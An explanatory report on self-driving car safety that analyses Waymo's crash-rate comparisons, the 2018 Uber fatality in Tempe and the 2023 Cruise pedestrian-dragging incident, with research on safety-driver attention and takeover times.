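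An early test in Chandler, Arizona, showed the danger of stopping in the lane. According to Voice Media Group, a newspaper publisher, a Waymo minivan braked suddenly in the middle lane of three. Its backup driver recalled the accompanying code as "stop recommended". A pickup truck behind the minivan swerved but clipped the back of it. Nobody was hurt.

A minimal risk manoeuvre is the action that brings a car to a minimal risk condition. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) distinguishes this condition from a "safe state", because a stopped car may still face unacceptable risk. For example, a car with a failed computer might be stopped just beyond a blind bend.

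The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith has for years wanted SAE International to set a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he applies this to cars that stop while they wait for remote help. He accepts a system as Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits, but treats a car that simply pauses as a different case. Without a minimum standard, an automated driving system could qualify as Level 4 by stopping in a busy junction whenever it could not determine how to proceed.

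Few rules cover what happens after the stop. Under EU rules, a fully automated vehicle may move again only after its self-checks, an operator on board or a remote operator confirms that the cause of the stop has gone. *Automated vehicles* (2026) finds the rest of the procedure largely unspecified, including how to remove a defective car from the road. Someone has to weigh the risk of leaving the car where it is against the risk of moving it.

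### Crash rates over 271 million miles

On 24 September 2026, Waymo (2026) announced updated safety figures. By the end of June, where the figures stop, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with an estimate of how many average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

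| Outcome of crash | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |

The counts follow from Waymo's percentages and its estimate of how many crashes its cars avoided. The intervals use the exact Poisson method, a standard way to express the uncertainty of a count, and treat the human rate as known. The first interval is the widest because it is based on only three serious crashes, a number that chance could have changed noticeably. Even its lower end is a large reduction. The intervals account only for chance, so they would not show whether the human benchmark was too high.

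The estimated reduction in injury crashes has also been stable. An earlier Waymo study of 7.1 million miles found an 80% reduction, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), and the mileage has since grown 38-fold.

The reduction varies by crash type. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 predicted by the benchmark, and seven with pedestrians, compared with 93. The reduction was smallest for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 instead of the expected 169, and these now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* does not use mileage and compares only the mix of crash types across driverless companies. It similarly found that intersection and single-vehicle crashes make up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers.

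### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The Waymo data in the comparison comes from reports that NHTSA has required since 2021 under its Standing General Order. The human data comes from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven, for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo leaves freeways out of the human data because it still has too few freeway miles to compare, so the results apply to surface streets.

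Waymo then makes three choices that affect the answer.

Waymo is right to count the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that drives 100 miles and hits someone else's car has the same record as either driver. US police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so a benchmark based on crashes would make human drivers appear nearly twice as safe as they are.

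Waymo also corrects for injury crashes that are not reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% go unreported, so Waymo divides the police figure by 0.68. Without this correction, the human injury rate would be 2.56 per million miles, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not apply it to the figures for serious injuries and airbag deployments.

The last choice is how to account for location, because crash rates are higher in dense districts, where robotaxis spend much of their time. Waymo divides each area into small cells and weights each cell's human crash rate by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. It cannot yet do the same for time of day, because the human mileage data are yearly averages.

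### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, studied crashes involving several companies' Level 4 vehicles. Its paper, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), started from 1,692 reports to NHTSA from mid-2021 to the end of 2024. Removing duplicates and incidents that did not qualify left 736 crashes.

They then read each account and asked, "Would a reasonable person have reported this incident to police" if the vehicle had no costly sensors or company name on its side? This test replaces the correction for unreported human crashes because it removes the robotaxi crashes that an ordinary driver would not have reported either. Only 22% of the crashes met this standard, even counting the doubtful ones.

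Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that researchers judged a reasonable person would report. That rate was 68% below that of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. For injury crashes, the reduction was 81%. Judging what a reasonable person would report is subjective, but two of the three researchers had to agree on each case, and the full group discussed any case where they did not.

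Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the difference, and the injury figures support this. More than half of the recorded human crashes in San Francisco involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix, as one would expect if San Francisco's police record fewer minor collisions. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 81% lower in Phoenix. Austin's rate was 3% higher, but this is based on only two Waymo crashes.

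The study also makes it possible to see how much Waymo's adjustments for location matter. The table shows human injury rates per million miles.

| City | Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | The same, corrected for unreported injuries | Waymo's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

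Waymo's benchmark and the one from Teoh and colleagues agree almost exactly in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's is 3.6 times as high. Much of the difference is probably because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urbanised area, including suburbs, while Waymo gives most weight to the dense districts where its cars drive. This weighting is fair, but it makes San Francisco the city where Waymo's result depends most on its own model. Waymo's injury rate there would be 64% lower than the corrected rate of 1.87, rather than the 90% lower it is against Waymo's own benchmark.

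### Objections to the evidence

Waymo chose the method, and its staff wrote most of the studies behind it. The company replies that several of those papers have passed peer review and that anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. The IIHS result is stronger support because outside researchers judged the crashes. But they also had to take the mileage from Waymo, since no national rule requires companies to report it. No other company publishes enough mileage for a similar study, so the results cannot be extended to other robotaxis. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey concluded that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that the present data would not allow continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

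Another objection is that average human driving is too low a standard because it includes people who are drunk, distracted or asleep. Teoh and colleagues accept comparisons both with how people drive and with how well they could drive. Waymo has compared its system with a model of an unimpaired, attentive driver, but only in simulated conflicts, because nobody knows how many miles real drivers cover in that state.

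In a study of 25 million miles, Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims for Waymo's cars with those for human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, which have better safety equipment than the average car. Waymo's cars had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer bodily injury claims. The comparison accounts for the age of the cars but not for the state of the human drivers.

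Empty cars complicate the injury figures because they have fewer people to hurt. Of the 64 Waymo vehicles in the IIHS count, 31 were empty. Waymo points out that its injury figures include people outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard. The reduction in airbag deployments is also 82%, so empty seats cannot explain most of the reduction in injuries.

By Hubbard's count, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California had no rider, so the cars drive about 1.9 miles for each mile with a passenger. If that share held everywhere, the injury reduction per passenger mile would be about 66% compared with a private car that carries its owner the whole way. The reduction should be larger compared with taxis and human-driven ride-hailing cars, which also drive empty between fares.

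Waymo's rate of deaths is still uncertain. Quartz (2026) reported that analysts were concerned about how rare the worst crashes are and about the cars using only roads Waymo has mapped. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 involvements of human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or one every 45 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about six involvements over the 271.3 million miles Waymo has driven.

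Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes, but it reports three crashes that caused serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal. Human drivers would be expected to have about six fatal crashes over the same distance. If all three of Waymo's were fatal, chance could explain the difference, since three or fewer would occur about 15% of the time when the average is six. A count of zero or one would be hard to attribute to chance. If Waymo's true rate were half the human rate, it would need about 730 million miles in total for a clear difference, with eight fatal crashes expected for Waymo and 16 for human drivers. At four million miles a week, that would take over two more years.

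Waymo also points to simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler. Its system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These simulations suggest that the system could prevent many deaths, but they cannot reveal errors that appear only on real roads.

Finally, some failures, such as driving towards floodwater or blocking a fire engine, may cause no crash and so not show up in injury rates. After Waymo's cars stalled during a San Francisco blackout in December 2025, Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake.

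Waymo replies that its figures include any crash in which another vehicle hits a stopped Waymo car. But to match police records, it counts only crashes that involve contact with its car, so the comparison leaves out a crash in which a driver swerves round a stalled robotaxi and hits a cyclist. Data on human drivers has the same gap, though it matters more for a fleet whose cars stop in uncertain situations.

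### What a person on board could add

Waymo's results show that a car can have a lower crash rate than the average human driver without anyone ready to take the wheel. Remote assistance was available throughout those miles, so the results do not show whether the car could do as well without it.

To find out whether an attentive safety driver would lower the crash rate further, researchers would have to compare the same system with and without one. The IIHS data contain 25 Waymo crashes with a safety driver that met the reporting test, alongside the 64 without one. But Waymo publishes no mileage for supervised driving, so nobody outside the company can calculate both rates. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require companies to report both mileages.

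The crash descriptions give a rough idea of how often a human takeover might have helped. The Waymo car was stationary in 28 of the 64 driverless crashes. The researchers judged that it was, or might have been, the main contributor in ten. Taking over might most clearly have helped in those ten, although a good driver can sometimes avoid a crash that someone else causes. Almost half of the 64 cars were empty, so there was no passenger to use a steering wheel or brake pedal.

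A collision in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 shows how little time a person may have to intervene. A Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school and was travelling empty at 17 mph when a nine-year-old girl ran into the road from between two vehicles in a stationary queue. The car braked but hit her, causing minor injuries, according to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). A remote worker in Michigan called the emergency services afterwards and later directed the car to the kerb.

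At 17 mph a car covers more than seven metres in one second, about the time an alert driver needs to start braking. A person on board who waited to see the child before braking would probably not have done better than the ADS. But an attentive driver might have gone more slowly past a school at drop-off time. NHTSA is examining whether the car was cautious enough and whether it kept to the posted limits, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. The collision happened about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone, a distance the car would have covered in 1.6 seconds at 17 mph.

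## Uber in Tempe, 2018: a backup driver who did not intervene

At 9:58 p.m. on Sunday 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's own ADS, which Uber intended for Level 4. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, aged 44, sat alone at the wheel. She had several seconds to react and did not use them, whereas a person on board in Santa Monica eight years later would have had about a second. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the crash from the car's data and from a camera that faced the driver.

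### The last six seconds

The car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route and had been driving itself for 19 minutes. The road was dry and the street lights were on. Herzberg was walking from the median on the left towards the car's lane, where there was no crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | ADS | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 44 mph | | Looks down towards the centre console |
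| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detects Herzberg about 107 metres ahead; software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Changes her to an unknown object and predicts that she will stay still | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Switches between vehicle and unknown object; predicts that she will stay still or travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | 45 mph | Changes her to a bicycle, at first still, then travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
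| 1.5 | 44 mph | Changes her to an unknown object partly in the car's lane; plans to steer round her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Changes her to a bicycle in the car's path; can no longer steer round her; holds off braking for one second | Looks up about one second before impact |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | Disengages | Steers left |
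| 0.7 after impact | 37 mph | | Brakes |

Each time the software changed its classification, it discarded Herzberg's earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily towards the car's lane. Uber had also not programmed the ADS to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although its safety drivers often met jaywalkers and were trained to handle them.

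Uber called the one-second delay "action suppression" and used it to prevent violent braking for false alarms. It applied when avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very abrupt change in braking. The delay gave the software time to check whether the hazard was real and gave the driver a chance to take over, but the car did not signal to the driver that it had begun. When the second ended, the ADS would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently. If the car had braked at 7 metres per second squared as soon as the delay began, it would have hit Herzberg at about 18 mph instead of 39. This estimate ignores the time brakes take to build up force.

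The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency brake could detect pedestrians, but Uber switched it off whenever the ADS was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The factory system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, but a closed-course test by Thatcham Research in Britain supports the result. In that test, the same model of car either avoided a moving dummy with a bicycle or slowed sharply before hitting it.

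Vasquez was looking down at the console, where she had put her phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving. In the three minutes before the crash she looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds. On the first lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. Her account with a video service was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet, which showed the route and let drivers log events, but the tablet's data showed no interaction at the time.

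An attentive driver could probably have stopped in time. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, 74 metres from the crash site, with Herzberg in clear view. The NTSB calculated that full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car in time. That estimate looks cautious, because at the hardest braking the road allowed, the car needed about 22 metres to stop, so the driver would have had roughly 2.6 seconds to start braking.

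### Probable cause, Uber's changes and the prosecution

The board found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the ADS because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It also cited Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other factors it listed were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

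Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road from the driver's seat while the other logged events on a laptop. Uber then moved the logging to a tablet and removed the second person, which let it run more cars. The remaining driver had more to do and nobody beside them to notice a lapse in attention.

Uber had cameras facing its drivers, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they still caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rules, and dismissed nine of them, so the problem was probably not confined to Vasquez. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed her recordings before the crash, and she had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

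Uber stopped all road tests the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. It had made these changes:

- The ADS kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere.
- Uber removed the one-second delay and let the ADS brake hard even when it could only reduce the force of a crash.
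- Volvo's emergency brake stayed on while the ADS was driving.
- Two people rode in each car, and a camera sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds.
- Drivers spent at most four hours of a shift at the wheel, with a break after two.

In Uber's own simulation, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided hitting Herzberg. The engineers already knew which crash the software had to prevent, so this is weak evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar situation. The extra braking and supervision would also help with errors nobody had foreseen.

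Arizona prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded not guilty. She had told investigators that she was not using her phone, according to DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020). Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that on 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Negligent homicide carried a minimum of one year in prison. ABC15's *Backup driver in self driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty* adds that her conviction would become a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

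### Why it is hard to watch a system that rarely fails

*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, had already described this kind of job. Her examples came from industrial plants and aircraft, where a computer runs a process and a person takes over when something goes wrong. She wrote that designers who consider people unreliable automate as much as they can, which leaves people to do whatever could not be automated and to watch the rest.

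Bainbridge argues that automation makes both of these jobs harder. Manual skills fade without practice, yet a person taking over from a failing system needs more skill than usual because the situation is already abnormal. They also need to know what has been happening. Plant operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process, but a safety driver who looks up from a phone may have one second.

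Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An automatic alarm can do the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in.

Her remedy depends on how quickly the process fails. If it can safely run on for several minutes, a person may have time to diagnose the fault and shut it down. If it fails within seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she concludes that nobody should build the process. Uber's software did the reverse in an emergency, holding off the brakes with 1.2 seconds left and relying on the driver.

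The half-hour limit does not explain Vasquez's behaviour well, because she was looking down at the console before the car reached a public road. Growing trust is a better explanation. She had completed the route 73 times with the ADS driving, a total of about 820 miles. If nothing bad happens when a driver looks away, looking away again feels safer. The NTSB calls this automation complacency, and cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. Improving the ADS can therefore make its safety driver less reliable.

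Drivers may also feel less responsible for what the car does. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which people's sense of causing an action weakened as automation increased. Drivers can still be held legally responsible, as Vasquez was.

A driver who looks away also loses track of the scene. Before they can choose between braking and steering, they have to look up, see the pedestrian, recognise that she is crossing, predict where she will be and notice that the car is not slowing.

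### How long a takeover takes

In a typical takeover experiment, a volunteer sits in a simulator while the car drives itself, until an alarm sounds or a hazard appears. Researchers then measure how long the volunteer takes to steer, brake or press a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 such studies with 4,556 participants in total. The 520 mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds.

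If a driver takes two to three seconds to take over and start braking, a car at 40 mph covers 36 to 54 metres in that time. Braking at 7 metres per second squared takes another 23 metres, so the car stops 59 to 76 metres from where the takeover began.

Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same experiments. The last column of this table converts their results into distance at 40 mph.

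| Condition | Change in average takeover time | Change in distance |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s | +24 m |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | +1.19 s | +21 m |
| Hands-free visual task, compared with no task | +0.29 s | +5 m |
| Warning, compared with no warning | −0.58 s | −10 m |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s | −18 m |
| Warning by sound, compared with a visual warning alone | −1.41 s | −25 m |

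The results for closed eyes and for sound each come from five or fewer studies, but the table suggests that what drivers are holding matters more than whether they are looking at a screen. It also suggests that experiments overstate how quickly drivers respond, because 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people under several conditions, and practice made them faster.

The averages leave out people who never responded, and these people matter most for safety. Zhang and colleagues warn that crashes depend on the slowest responses, such as those of a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their results cannot show how much time is safe. Nearly all the studies used simulators, where slow reactions put nobody in physical danger.

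Fast takeovers can come with abrupt braking, swerving or smaller safety margins, according to *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026), which tests reminders that combine smell and sound. Volunteers sat through 20 minutes of monotonous Level 3 driving before taking over, and the researchers judged both how fast they reacted and how well they drove afterwards. In a review of takeover research, Liang (2025) reports that drivers with more time generally take over more slowly but better.

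### Drivers who get no warning

Vasquez had taken over promptly earlier on the same trip. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car sounded an alert because the ADS was disengaging, and she took the wheel three seconds later. The car alerted her only 0.2 seconds before it hit Herzberg, so she had to notice for herself that the ADS had failed.

In most takeover research, drivers get a warning, as they do in Level 3 systems. Only 34 of the 520 average takeover times that Zhang and colleagues collected came from drivers without one. When the same study tested drivers with and without a warning, the warned drivers were faster. Across all the studies, drivers without a warning took 2.40 seconds on average, compared with 2.75 for those with one, but the two groups faced different situations.

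A driver who gets no warning must also judge whether the car will handle the hazard. Drivers who always act at once will often take over unnecessarily, but waiting to see whether the car brakes leaves less time to react. Uber expected its drivers to intervene only when a collision was imminent, which encouraged them to wait.

If a driver had braked fully 2.40 seconds after the car left the bend, the car would have stopped about four metres short of Herzberg. Braking at 2.72 seconds would have left it hitting her at about 15 mph. A typical attentive driver would therefore have had enough time to avoid hitting her, but only just.

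Two simulator studies from 2026 tested failures that came without a warning. In one, by George and colleagues, 24 drivers supervised a car that repeatedly overtook slower traffic at 50 km/h. On every automated run, the car's planned path led into a motorcyclist unless the driver corrected the steering. The driver and the ADS shared the steering continuously in one mode, while in the other the ADS gave up control when the driver turned the wheel firmly enough. Drivers who had to fight the steering more tended to feel that the car understood them less, and drivers said that the steering's resistance reduced their sense of control. Safety drivers therefore need controls that yield easily when they intervene.

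In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) put 48 drivers through six unannounced failures each, half with visible hazards and half with hidden ones, such as a pedestrian behind a parked vehicle. Some drivers had a windscreen display that outlined the objects the car had detected, showed its planned path, or did both. Outlining objects improved drivers' awareness of the scene the most, and the analysis suggests that the displays improved takeovers by improving awareness. In Tempe, a display like this might have shown an alert driver that the car's path ran past or through Herzberg, but it would not have helped a driver who was looking at the console.

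Neither experiment can show how people behave after months without a failure. George and colleagues told their volunteers to expect dangerous errors, and each run lasted less than two minutes. Vasquez had far less reason to expect an error. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which drivers facing unannounced failures braked later than people driving an ordinary car. Even in the laboratory, then, supervising may leave drivers less prepared than driving would.

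### Can safety drivers be made reliable?

Uber could have improved the conditions Vasquez worked under, so her failure does not prove that safety drivers are useless. Companies can select, train and monitor employees and dismiss those who break the rules, but a carmaker cannot do any of this with its customers.

Experience can help too. *Autonomous Shuttle Operation for Vulnerable Populations* (2024) describes a trial in which shuttle operators learned to recognise situations that caused malfunctions and took control before anything went wrong. The shuttle's manufacturer refused to release the operating data, so outsiders cannot tell how often this worked. The operators learned from seeing repeated failures. As failures become rarer, drivers have less to learn from, which is why Bainbridge expected the most successful automated systems to need the greatest investment in training.

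Driver cameras can detect the behaviour recorded in Tempe. If a camera had sounded a chime whenever Vasquez looked away for three seconds, it would have sounded about three seconds before impact on her final glance. That would have left her one to two seconds to look up, understand the scene and brake, which might not have been enough. But the chime would also have sounded for the seven long glances in the previous three minutes and for many earlier ones, and a supervisor could have ended the drive. A camera therefore protects people mainly by changing drivers' habits, provided that someone acts on its reports.

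A camera can measure where a driver is looking but not whether they are thinking about the road. *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023) proposes combining data about the driver and the vehicle into a measure of attention that could trigger a warning. It also says that a company's safety case must consider both how the ADS is likely to fail and how well people actually supervise it. A driver who can correct a slow drift out of lane may be unable to correct a sudden swerve.

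A second crew member can also watch the road and makes it harder for the driver to watch television unnoticed. Pennsylvania's 2018 guidance called for a second person in tests above 25 mph unless the driver had enhanced training. The process was voluntary, but by late 2019 all the developers testing there used two people, according to the NTSB. The second person usually cannot steer or brake and has to alert the driver, which takes time. Both people may also come to trust the car too much.

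Short shifts limit fatigue. Before the crash, Uber let its drivers go up to 4.5 hours without a break. It later cut the limit to two hours, which was a clear improvement but still four times as long as Bainbridge thought people could watch effectively. Her half-hour limit may be too strict for city driving, which offers more to look at than a steady dial.

The board concluded only that Uber's second driver and live monitoring began to address the company's oversight failures. Uber's earlier record shows that takeovers also carry some risk. From September 2016 until the Tempe crash, its cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car. In one of the other four, a safety driver took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and steered into a parked car.

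### What disengagement records show

Each time a safety driver takes control or the ADS hands it back, the company can record a disengagement. California requires companies that test with safety drivers to report these every year. Engineers can use the records to find where the software performs poorly, and a falling disengagement rate is some evidence of progress if the roads and the rules for drivers stay the same.

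Takeover records are a poor way to compare companies. Suppose one fleet records ten takeovers in 10,000 miles, nine precautionary, while another records two over the same distance, both of which narrowly prevent a crash. The second fleet's rate looks five times better, although its ADS needed a takeover twice as often. A company can also lower its rate by choosing easier roads or telling drivers to wait longer. The NTSB cites Koopman and Osyk's criticism that mandatory reporting may lead developers to keep the ADS engaged closer to the limit of safe operation.

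Uber asked its drivers to mark each takeover on a tablet as either a response to a possible hazard or a reaction to odd but harmless behaviour. These labels are more useful than a bare count of takeovers, but they depend on the driver's judgement. Engineers can replay the event in a simulator to find out what would have happened without the takeover, although the result depends on how well they model the other road users.

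A disengagement count also omits every hazard that the driver failed to notice, unless it ends in a crash. Vasquez's long glances away from the road caused no disengagements. The ADS disengaged when she turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, which would add one to a simple count, just as a successful takeover would.

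## Cruise in San Francisco, 2023: an automatic pull-over that dragged a pedestrian

In Tempe, the ADS failed and the person who should have intervened did not. Five years later, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and stopped, then dragged her along the street while performing an automatic pull-over as its fallback. Cruise was founded in 2013, and General Motors (GM) held about 79% of it. The company had offered driverless rides in the city since September 2021 and had charged for them since June 2022.

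Most of the evidence comes from two investigations that Cruise commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel studied what the company told its regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent studied the car's data. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the CPUC, one of its two California regulators, with parts of Exponent's redacted. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included GM and that its report omits GM's internal discussions. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merges the two reports' timelines and advises readers to assume that each report presents Cruise as favorably as possible.

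### From the crosswalk to the second stop

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, the Cruise car, a converted Chevrolet Bolt with nobody aboard, was stopped at a red light on Cyril Magnin Street at Market Street, with a Nissan Sentra on its left. Both cars set off when the light turned green. A woman then entered the crosswalk on the far side against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way.

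| Seconds before (−) or after impact with the Cruise car | Cruise car's speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 mph | The woman enters the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 13.5 mph | She leaves the Cruise car's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 mph | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | 18.4 mph | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | 19.1 mph | The ADS sends commands to brake and steer |
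| 0 | 18.6 mph | The front bumper hits her |
| 0.23 | | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 mph | The car stops |
| 1.83 | | The car moves off with her underneath |
| 5.8 | | The ADS detects a mismatch in wheel speeds and starts to stop the car |
| 8.8 | 0 mph | The car stops again, about 20 feet (six metres) further on |

The car reached 7.7 mph while dragging her. She survived with severe injuries, and the Nissan's driver fled.

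Exponent concluded that the Cruise car might not have been able to avoid the initial impact with the pedestrian, and that a reasonable human driver probably could not have either. But by Exponent's own figures, the car would have missed her if the ADS had ordered full braking as she landed, and the ADS took another half a second to do so.

On Exponent's figures, a human driver could have stopped in time by braking within about 2.1 seconds of the Nissan hitting the pedestrian. Exponent assumed a reaction time of two to three seconds, so the quickest drivers in that range could just have stopped, and slightly slower ones would have hit her at a lower speed. Stopping was possible even though the reaction time and the 1.1 to 1.2 seconds of braking add up to more than the 2.9 seconds between the two impacts, because a braking car takes longer to reach the same spot. This assumes that the drivers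 reacted to the collision in the next lane, which Exponent expects only some to do.

Koopman also faults the car's earlier behaviour. It accelerated the whole time the woman was crossing its lane because the ADS predicted that she would be gone before the car arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down or take other care when they approach someone in a crosswalk. The ADS had also predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that could meet, but it checked only whether either would enter the car's path.

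### Why the car moved off

After a collision, Cruise's software used the type of object and the side of the car it had hit, among other factors, to estimate the severity and choose a response. It located the impact from the object's last tracked position. The woman was so close to the car that its lidar detected only one raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

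A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. The software treated the supposed side impact as less serious and chose an "outermost lane stop", which moves the car out of traffic. The car was already in the outermost lane, so it should have stayed there. But the stored map had the wrong label for the lane's edge, and the software rejected the position. Correcting either the impact classification or the map label would probably have kept the car still.

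The software also lost track of the woman as a pedestrian, but Exponent found that this did not affect the decision to pull over. Cruise's collision system treated anything that was not a vehicle or other large object as a possible person. The rule therefore allowed a car to move after hitting a possible person, at least in some side impacts. Better sensing would have prevented this dragging, but the rule would still have been dangerous for a cyclist who fell under the side of a car.

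Pulling over usually lowers the risk after a collision because another vehicle may hit a car that stays in its lane. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* gives this as the purpose of the manoeuvre and notes that Cruise's cars stayed where they were after some collisions. Moving is safer only if the ADS has correctly located everyone, including anyone under the car. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault, so backup brakes and computers like Waymo's would not have helped. A side camera showed the woman's lower legs throughout, but the ADS detected them only briefly and never identified them.

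The car stopped the second time because her body was holding back a wheel and the ADS treated the uneven wheel speeds as a problem with the car. Without that check, the car could have continued for up to 100 feet looking for a place to stop.

### What a human could have done

Nobody tried to override the car in those nine seconds, so we have to infer from the timeline what each form of override could have achieved.

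A driver would have had a much better chance of preventing the dragging than the first impact. Exponent concluded that an alert driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without investigating. The first stop lasted only a twentieth of a second, so the driver would have had to react to the impact itself. A driver who braked within 1.6 seconds would have done so before the car moved off. Takeovers without a warning took an average of 2.40 seconds in the studies that Zhang and colleagues collected, and by then the car would have been moving for just over half a second.

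Even a distracted driver might have done this, because a wheel going over a person is hard to miss. In Tempe, by contrast, nothing alerted Vasquez until 0.2 seconds before impact. The Bolt still had a steering wheel and pedals, unlike the Origin, which Cruise was developing without them. Koopman argues that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early.

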